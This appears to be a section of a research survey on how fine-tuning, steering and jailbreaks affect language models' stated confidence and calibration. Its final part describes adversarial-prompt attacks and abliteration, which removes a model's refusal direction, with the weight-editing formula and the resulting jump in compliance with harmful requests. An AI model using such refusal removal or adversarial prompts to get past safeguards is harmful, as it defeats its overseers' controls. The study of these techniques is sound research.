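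The model can memorise answers to questions it has already seen, however, and the loss then keeps falling as p approaches 1. Repeated passes through the data raise the model's probabilities, and this increase can carry over to new questions that it answers no more accurately than before. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a related problem. If the example answers contain facts that the base model never learned, training rewards it for giving plausible answers when it is unsure.

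Preference training has a different effect. In its standard form, the ideal trained model gives a response y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r is a reward based on human ratings and β controls how close the model stays to its old behaviour. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and A earns one more point of reward. With β = 0.5, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 11, which is a probability of 92%. A was already the likelier answer, so the model's top choice is no more accurate than before.

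*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises two explanations from 2025 for models' overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues attributed it to the way preference training draws probability away from alternative answers that may be correct. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in this training often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are right.

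Distillation can directly teach a model to be overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which a model answers a question and states its confidence, while a copy that has also seen extra material, such as the solution, scores each token. Training pushes the model to match the copy. The extra material justifies the copy's confidence, but the model learns to state the same confidence without that material. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97% after one form of distillation. Its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.587 to 0.486, leaving it less overconfident than before but still badly so.

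### From base model to assistant

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally see, to find out whether the format itself was to blame. These are averages over the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated percentage |
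|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.608 |

Fine-tuning itself did most of the harm to calibration, and the chat format made it slightly worse. The effect varied widely between models. Expected calibration error (ECE) from token probabilities rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

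The errors in stated confidence look very large partly because the models had to rate all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. Their ratings for a single question often added up to far more than 100%. The error would normally be smaller for a user who sees only the chosen answer.

The same study found that models are overconfident in their own responses. The researchers put an answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B, and it was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested.

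In the multiple-choice version, many of the answers presented as the model's own were options it would not have picked. The higher confidence therefore can't come from privileged knowledge of how the model reached the answer. It depends on who appears to be speaking, a distinction that models learn in chat training. Pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence improved calibration on average in all the tests, including school maths and questions without answer options.

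Further fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on other tasks generally worsened the Brier score, which measures the gap between confidence and correctness, and standard supervised fine-tuning worsened it especially. The paper's gentler training method still worsened the score by 9.1 points.

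A fine-tuned model may still hold information that it no longer reports. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), models fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset became much less likely to report not knowing an answer, but simple classifiers could still identify the questions outside the models' knowledge from their activations.

### The 216-combination study

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests supervised fine-tuning much more broadly, although it uses only scores computed from outside the model, not stated confidence. It covers 216 combinations of three tasks (English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school maths), six models (from the old and small BART to Qwen2.5-14B) and 12 confidence scores.

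A translation can be partly right, so the study replaces ECE with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The researchers discard outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. They compare the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst output:

PRR = (AUC_confidence − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

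A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose four translations have quality scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. As the oracle discards the worst three one at a time, the average quality of those left rises from 0.60 to 0.73, 0.90 and 1.00. If a confidence score ranks the middle two in the wrong order, the averages are 0.60, 0.73, 0.70 and 1.00. With random discarding, the expected average stays at 0.60. The gains over random discarding add up to 0.63 for the confidence score and 0.83 for the oracle, so the PRR is 0.63/0.83, or 0.76.

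The paper calls this calibration, but PRR measures ranking, so like AUROC it can miss overconfidence.

After fine-tuning, PRR worsened in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and improved in 104 (47 statistically significant). The paper concludes that nobody can predict the direction from the original model, so operators need to retest a confidence score after fine-tuning.

The nearly even split is probably an artefact, however, because the count appears to ignore that some of the 12 scores rise when a model is more confident while others, such as token entropy, fall. Average token probability improved in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task, and average token entropy, which measures nearly the same thing in reverse, "worsened" in the same 13. But a more detailed table for BART on translation shows both improving, from 0.09 to 0.37 and from 0.11 to 0.38 respectively.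 If all the scores were counted in the same direction, improvements would probably outnumber deteriorations.

The starting point also matters, because an untuned model may not attempt the task properly. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison starting from the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data). PRR then worsened in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were statistically significant.

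The performance of individual confidence scores could still change sharply during training, with PRR falling by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The best score could also change. For Qwen2.5-14B on translation, one score worked well in the early epochs and another worked better later. An operator who tests a confidence score on one checkpoint but deploys a different checkpoint may therefore get quite different results.

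Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident after fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of outputs, and the reverse happened on 12%. Probabilities generally rose gradually with each epoch whether or not the answers improved, as expected from the memorisation argument. Flan-T5 was a clear exception on translation, where 80% of its outputs became underconfident.

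Scores based on consistency seemed to drift the other way, toward underconfidence. These scores come from running the model several times with parts of the network randomly switched off and comparing the outputs. The paper reports that quality often rose while confidence fell. But the score behind this finding measures disagreement between the outputs, so a lower value means higher confidence. If the researchers did not reverse the score, confidence and quality actually rose together, and the reported underconfidence is another artefact.

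Confidence can also track how familiar a question is. On reading comprehension and maths, the fine-tuned models were slightly more confident on test items that resembled something in the training data, and the link was statistically significant. In BART and Flan-T5, confidence rankings often went wrong even though output quality had not changed.

### Languages missing from the tuning data

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on widely used instruction datasets and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. Confidence rose even in languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data, while accuracy in those languages improved little or not at all. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same. Testing a tuned model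 only in English would not reveal that its confidence had risen more than its accuracy in other languages.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Across the 42 languages, tuning on one dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, but raised Mistral-7B's only from 0.041 to 0.053. On a second, harder test in 29 languages, Mistral's ECE fell slightly.

Label smoothing prevented most of the damage to calibration. It takes a small share of the correct answer's 100% target and spreads it evenly over all the options, including the correct one. With four options and 10% smoothing, the targets are 92.5% for the correct answer and 2.5% for each of the others, so training no longer pushes the model's probability towards 100%. With smoothing applied to the tuning data alone, Gemma's ECE was 0.044 instead of 0.317, and its accuracy was almost the same.

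### Training that repairs confidence

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration without a special method. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-weight model to predict users' next "likes" on a Luxembourgish dataset reduced its ECE to 0.0056. The model's average confidence was 78% when it was right and 66% when it was wrong. The loss function favours good calibration if the training and test questions are alike and the model does not just memorise the answers.

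To repair stated confidence, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the confidence number itself. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. The software reads the probability q_i that the model assigns to each possible number i from 0 to 100, then computes the tokenized Brier score:

loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its confidence number according to those probabilities, with y again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on one kind of question. Always stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while 90% gives 0.25 and 100% gives 0.30. More generally, if the true chance of being right is η, stating i% gives an expected loss of η(1 − η) + (i/100 − η)². The loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to η. The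 method requires only labels for which answers were right, not the correct confidence for each.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and four others.

| Average over five datasets | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
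| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Both calibration and ranking improved, so the training did more than lower every confidence score, but the gains were uneven. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while Qwen's was still 0.421 after training on the same dataset, and Qwen did not improve on school maths. The trained models also still separated right from wrong answers better than the originals when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number.

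Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence too, but it can only reinforce numbers that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The researchers therefore fine-tune the models on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the success rate and that answer's own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%, so the average target is 60%, the same as the success rate.

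On maths problems, this fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.344 to 0.142, and reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence then lowered it to 0.086. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers left ECE at 0.315. On general questions, the initial fine-tuning improved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, and reinforcement learning with the confidence reward then raised AUROC to 0.713.

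Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say yes or no when asked whether they knew an answer. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on its answers and its claims to know them, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. They evaluated the result with d′, which here measures how well a "yes" separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Qwen2.5 3B improved from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95 and GPT-5.2 at 0.94, though Qwen knew far fewer of the answers.

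Such training sometimes fails, as in Cacioli's attempt to improve confidence on science questions, described in the previous section. Successes are also easy to overstate. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure came from stated confidence and the second from a probe trained on the model's activations.

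### Whether the repair lasts

No study appears to have calibrated a model's stated confidence, fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose, and then measured its stated confidence again. Li and colleagues tested their models on new datasets but did not train them further. The second training stage in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also rewards accurate confidence. Park and colleagues taught a model fictional facts, but before the confidence training. Zhang and colleagues report that their method prevents "calibration forgetting" over successive tasks, but the later tasks also include calibration training.

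The closest evidence concerns thresholds on token probabilities. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) took the set of answers to each question that a model gave a probability above a threshold. They chose the threshold so that the set would contain the right answer 90% of the time, then kept it fixed while fine-tuning the models on a series of other tasks. In the worst case, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61% in Llama-3 8B, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. Ten standard methods for preserving accuracy during repeated fine-tuning did not solve the problem.

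With 200 labelled examples per task, resetting the threshold after each round cut the loss of coverage on the most varied series of tasks from 33 points to 2. A repair to stated confidence might last longer than a fixed threshold because it changes the model itself, but later training can overwrite those changes. Repeating the repair would at least be quick for a small model, since Li and colleagues' training took four minutes on four graphics processors.

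## Steering a model's stated confidence

Steering lets an experimenter raise or lower a model's stated confidence without retraining, then check whether the model's other behavior changes too. If it does, the stated confidence probably reflects something the model uses; if not, it is little more than an output setting. The results so far suggest that stated confidence is closely tied to whether a model will stand by its answer, and only loosely to whether the answer is right.

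### Finding a confidence direction

Researchers usually find the direction by subtraction, taking the average activation on high-confidence trials minus the average on low-confidence trials. Done carelessly, this could produce a direction for easy questions, since easy questions attract high confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, avoid this by comparing trials on the same question. They ask each question under 11 prompts, one of which tells the model to assume it is probably wrong, while another calls it a capable problem solver. For each question q they compute

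d_q = (mean activation when stated confidence is above 75%) − (mean activation when it is below 25%)

The steering vector is the average of d_q over all questions that produced both high and low trials. This controls for question difficulty, but the two kinds of trial had different prompts, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

Miao and Ungar steered three models while the models rated their chance of solving a problem, without solving it. These are the average ratings on MATH, a set of competition problems:

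| Steering strength α | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 37.4% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 57.2% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% |

An α of 1 would add a vector as long as the average activation at that layer, so these steering vectors are large. The confidence ratings change roughly linearly with α, although Mistral's did not change between α = 0 and α = 0.25. Qwen's changed much less on some other datasets (from 52.6% to 64.1% on TruthfulQA).

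A vector built only from maths problems also worked on trivia questions, where it raised Llama's stated confidence from 6.0% to 76.5%. Vectors from the base models worked on the chat versions too, but less smoothly. Llama's chat version stated 87.8% confidence without steering, 85.8% at a steering strength of −0.25, and 11.4% at −0.75. Unsteered Llama's average stated confidence on MMLU was 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another, so something besides the steering must have differed.

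### Why the number can move while ability stays put

Miao and Ungar also trained two linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

To see why this matters, let a be a unit vector along the accuracy direction and v a unit vector along the steering direction. A probe reads accuracy from an activation h as a·h. After steering, the reading is

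a·(h + αv) = a·h + α(a·v)

where a·v is the cosine between the directions. With a cosine of 0.04, a push of 10 units along v changes the accuracy reading by only 0.4. The stated number can therefore climb while the network's information about its likely accuracy stays almost the same.

A low cosine is weak evidence of separation by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test by removing ten accuracy-related directions from the activations. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power. When they instead removed ten confidence-related directions, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%, so the separation is good but not complete.

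The calculation also covers only the layer where the vector is added, and later layers can mix the two signals. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering three models for one behaviour changes their other behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects.

The direct check is to measure accuracy under steering, but the evidence from it is weaker than the geometry suggests. Miao and Ungar's models solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run, so steering could not have changed their accuracy. When the models rated and solved a problem in one response, steering their confidence up lowered their accuracy. The confidence and accuracy directions found by subtraction had a cosine as low as −0.63 in that setting, compared with up to +0.26 when the models only gave a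 rating. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they appear to have recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the cause may be that the prompt also asked for a solution.

### Steering as a calibration repair

If stated confidence is too high, subtracting some of the confidence direction should help. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using two models of about 3 billion weights each and three sets of questions. The models answered each question first, then stated their confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step.

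To find what inflates the number, the researchers took wrong answers that the model had stated confidently and replaced each one in the transcript with the right answer. In the cases they selected, this lowered the model's confidence. They traced the change to about ten components of the network and, for each one, subtracted its average activation with the replacement from its average activation with the model's own answer. During the confidence step, they then subtracted α times this vector. ECE changed as follows:

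| Model and questions | Unsteered | α = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.217 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.201 |
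| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

Moderate steering worked best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Llama on MMLU, calibration was still improving at 0.8. Stronger steering clearly undid part of the gain for Qwen but made little difference for Llama, and every setting was still better calibrated at 0.8 than without steering. The decline may occur because strong steering produces activations unlike any the network normally computes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering at strength 2 kept activations within their natural range, while strength 5 moved their direction outside it.

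Steering can also make stated confidence worse in a way that ECE doesn't measure. For Llama on PopQA, going from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were already fixed, so confidence had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Platt scaling, an ordinary statistical correction, beat the best steering result in all four settings where Zhao and colleagues compared the methods. For Qwen on NQOpen, its ECE was 0.016, against 0.103 for steering. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to labelled answers, similar to what Khan and T did for quantized models. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence about the cause of overconfidence, and their most useful result for that purpose comes from a control experiment. Replacing the model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer lowered its internal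 preference for high confidence numbers almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer. The inflated confidence therefore depended on the answer being the model's own, consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are overconfident in their own responses.

A single steering strength cannot correct overconfidence on one question and underconfidence on another. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a strength for each question. They used an accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then steered the model until its stated confidence was close to that estimate. On MATH, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare average confidence over 50 runs with the success rate over 50 attempts, which removes much of the noise in a single report. The steered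 confidence only repeats the probe's estimate, so an operator with the probe could show users that estimate directly.

The same approach works on verbal hedging. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction for expressions of doubt and steered three models to hedge more on questions where their repeated answers disagreed in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses, averaged over three datasets. Roughly two thirds of that drop came from fewer wrong answers, and the rest from hedges added to wrong answers. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

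Steering towards correctness instead of confidence may avoid this trade-off. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering three models along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers improved their accuracy and calibration. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a similar direction shifted its results by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction had no significant effect.

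### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, lowering that confidence should make it decline more questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, giving Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from token probabilities, not stated confidence. The vector is the difference in activations between trials where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and trials where it was only slightly more probable.

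Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These pushes were at most 6% of the activations' length, far smaller than Miao and Ungar's. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer fell from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering. Between the same two conditions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43%.

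The team attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks, because their measure of the shift nearly determines the decision. It compares the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, and the model picks the most probable option. The steering vector has a similar problem, because the trials used to build it differ in how likely the model was to abstain.

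In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answers a question and rates its confidence without knowing that it will later have a chance to abstain. It then sees its answer again and either commits to it or replies "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Confidence computed from token probabilities showed no such gap.

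The gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict abstention very well, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that do not reason step by step, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). This supports the claim if token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer. That assumption is reasonable for these four models but doubtful for reasoning models, whose stated confidence often predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

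Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before it saw the option to abstain. A probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01. Some difference is expected, since the model makes the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have learned.

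The steering result is stronger evidence. Kumaran took the difference in activations between high and low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the equivalent vector for token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence with the remaining vector made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The test covers only one model because the two vectors were too similar to separate in the other, Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran claims that the stated number and the decision to abstain draw on a shared internal state, but not that the number causes the decision.

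### An output setting or something the model uses

The main argument that stated confidence is a superficial setting is that it changes easily and depends little on whether the answer is correct. Miao and Ungar could raise or lower it across subjects with one vector, and the components that Zhao and colleagues identified overlapped only slightly with those involved in recalling the facts.

Steering a model's confidence often changes more than the number it reports. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a steering direction without using any confidence reports. Qwen3-8B read conversations in which an AI had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 as feedback. The researchers, who knew the rule, subtracted the activations before a paragraph satisfied it from the activations after. Steering along this direction made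 the model more likely to agree that its unfinished solution to a maths problem would turn out correct. The effect reversed when they asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so the vector did more than promote the word "yes". The model also backtracked less ("Wait", "Actually") and put fewer comments in its code.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) similarly found that altering the internal features behind hedging words in Qwen3-4B also changed the model's numerical confidence and abstention. These results are hard to explain if stated confidence is only a matter of wording.

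The two sets of results are compatible if the model first assesses its answer and later turns that assessment into a number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* concludes that models store such an assessment just after the answer and retrieve it when asked. The effect of steering would then depend on the layer. Miao and Ungar intervened about three quarters of the way through the network or later, where steering might change mostly the number, while the abstention experiments intervened nearer the middle. On this account, stated confidence does reflect an internal quantity that the model uses, but the quantity is closer to willingness to commit to an answer than to the chance of being right. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that, for other kinds of numerical self-rating, asking for the rating can itself displace the internal state that the rating is supposed to describe.

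### Steering for unrelated traits

Nearly all of these experiments steer the model along a direction chosen for its link to confidence, doubt or correctness. None of the main experiments tests whether the model can detect the steering.

| Study | Source of the direction | What steering changed |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | High and low stated confidence | Stated confidence |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model's own wrong answers and substitutes | Stated confidence, calibration |
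| Ji and colleagues | Hedged and assertive answers | Hedging, refusals, confident errors |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Token probabilities of answering and abstaining | Abstention, answer probabilities |
| Kumaran | High and low stated confidence | Abstention |
| Jiang and colleagues | Success and failure in a guessing game | Stated confidence, backtracking, code comments |

An operator is more likely to steer a model for a trait unrelated to confidence, such as being concise, friendly or thorough. No published study seems to have done this and compared the calibration of the model's stated confidence before and after.

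The closest evidence comes from Ong and colleagues, who scored 67 behaviours while steering for one at a time. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested affected each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A language model scored each behaviour from 1 to 4. For uncertainty, it rated how much the text disclosed, not whether the uncertainty was warranted. If accuracy stays the same, disclosing more uncertainty could improve an overconfident model's calibration but worsen a cautious model's.

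Jiang and colleagues found a stranger side effect, this time from training rather than steering. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", then asked the models to use that word when naming things in their code. The models wrote fewer comments, as they had when steered towards high confidence. Asking them to use other words had no such effect. Training a preference unrelated to confidence can therefore change how confidently a model behaves.

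## Self-reports under jailbreak prompts and with refusals removed

Researchers use the word "jailbreak" for adversarial prompts, removal of the refusal direction and harmful fine-tuning. All three can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, but they can have very different effects on its self-reports. An adversarial prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when someone starts a new conversation.

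Removing the refusal direction r can be temporary or permanent. The temporary version, described earlier, edits the activations while the model runs. The permanent version, often called abliteration, edits the weight matrices W that write to them:

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

The edited matrices can no longer write anything along r, so the effect is much the same.

### Stated confidence under adversarial prompts

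*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested whether adversarial prompts could lower a model's stated confidence. It used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller runs on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all long since replaced by newer models. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning.

The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, but usually by much less. Two of the main attacks lowered it by 5.8 and 7.6 percentage points, averaged over the two main models and all the question sets. On GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the drops averaged 4 to 7 points.

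Answers changed more than confidence did. The same two attacks changed 22% and 42% of the originally correct answers, and 35% and 74% of the incorrect ones. In a few settings, every originally correct answer changed. Much of this was probably ordinary sensitivity to changes in the prompt, because adding random words changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, compared with 56% for the strongest attack in that test. Random words lowered its average confidence by only 0.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the attack, so the loss of confidence depended on a deliberate attack.

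Stated confidence was also too stable in some situations. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence changed by less than 15% even with most of a question gone. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered confidence by at most 5%. Anyone who reviews only low-confidence answers would miss the extra errors that keep their high confidence, so these attacks are more worrying than attacks that lower confidence, which mostly cause unnecessary reviews. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence, which they expected to be harder because it was already high.

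The defences mostly failed. Paraphrasing or randomly perturbing the prompt did little to undo the attacks, and it also changed confidence on clean prompts, in one case raising it by 25 points. Filters meant to catch suspicious text missed most attacked prompts in most settings.

### Newer tests

Harmless rewording usually has little effect on stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. But stable reports can still be wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, averaged over ordinary variations of the prompt. It also found that one harmless paraphrase led Mistral-7B to almost never give a readable confidence level on three of five datasets.

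Asking a model to rate its confidence can make it easier to sway. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers pressed models over several rounds of conversation to abandon their answers. Models that also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 were less resistant in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Their confidence tended to decline over several rounds before they changed an answer, so the ratings gave some warning.

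Token probabilities are not a safe substitute for stated confidence, at least in models that accept images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks that leave the model's answer unchanged but make its token-probability confidence collapse. The researchers also trained probes to resist the attacks, but none was both informative on clean inputs and robust under attack.

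Jailbreak-style prompts can also improve calibration. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) applied jailbreak-style changes to harmless questions and gave them to four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They asked each question repeatedly and used the share of answers that matched the majority answer as the model's confidence. The best version of the method reduced calibration error (ECE) by 15.8% on average compared with repeating the unchanged question.

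Biéchy and colleagues propose that a jailbreak acts like a larger β in the preference-training formula given earlier, pulling the model back towards its old behaviour. With β = 1 instead of 0.5, answer A in the earlier example would have a probability of 80%, not 92%. The model still prefers A, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it is less overconfident. They prove that this reduces ECE in a sufficiently overconfident model, given enough samples. The proof does not show that real jailbreaks act this way, but the models' answers and reasoning did become more varied, which supports the idea. The result also concerns agreement between answers, so it does not show that jailbroken models state their confidence more accurately.

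### Claims to have a mind

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and having a soul. They created what they call "jailbroken" models by removing the refusal direction while the models ran, without using adversarial prompts or further training. This raised compliance on a set of harmful requests from under 10% to over 80%.

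| Average rise in self-ratings | All three models | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 2.59 | 1.20 | 5.74 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning before answering | 2.07 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 1.75 |

The overall rise of about 2.6 points depends heavily on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B. Without it, the average rise would be about 1.0 points. The rise for Gemma-2-9B when it answered directly was not statistically significant.

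The models' scores did not change significantly on any of three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. The estimates are uncertain by a few percentage points, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed, but the models' self-ratings rose without a large change in their reasoning about other minds.

The models also became more likely to attribute minds to other things. When they reasoned before answering, their ratings rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as cars and robots, 2.3 for natural things such as mountains and the ocean, and 1.6 for animals. If removing the refusal direction had uncovered the models' private knowledge of themselves, their self-ratings should have risen more than their ratings of the ocean.

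Kim and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with those of 500 people in the United States. The unaltered models gave lower ratings than people in all four categories. The altered models gave higher ratings than people, except for animals, where they came closer to the human average but stayed below it. If the human average is a reasonable guide, the change made the models' views of animals more accurate and their views of robots less accurate.

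A difference in activations may explain this. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the direction for attributing minds to nonhuman things was nearly at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests (97°, measured at one layer). In the instruction-tuned version, the angle was 122°, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Removing the refusal direction would then remove some of the resistance to attributing minds. There was no such shift for questions about physical properties, such as whether a robot is durable, which counts against the idea that the tuned model had simply linked refusing with saying no.

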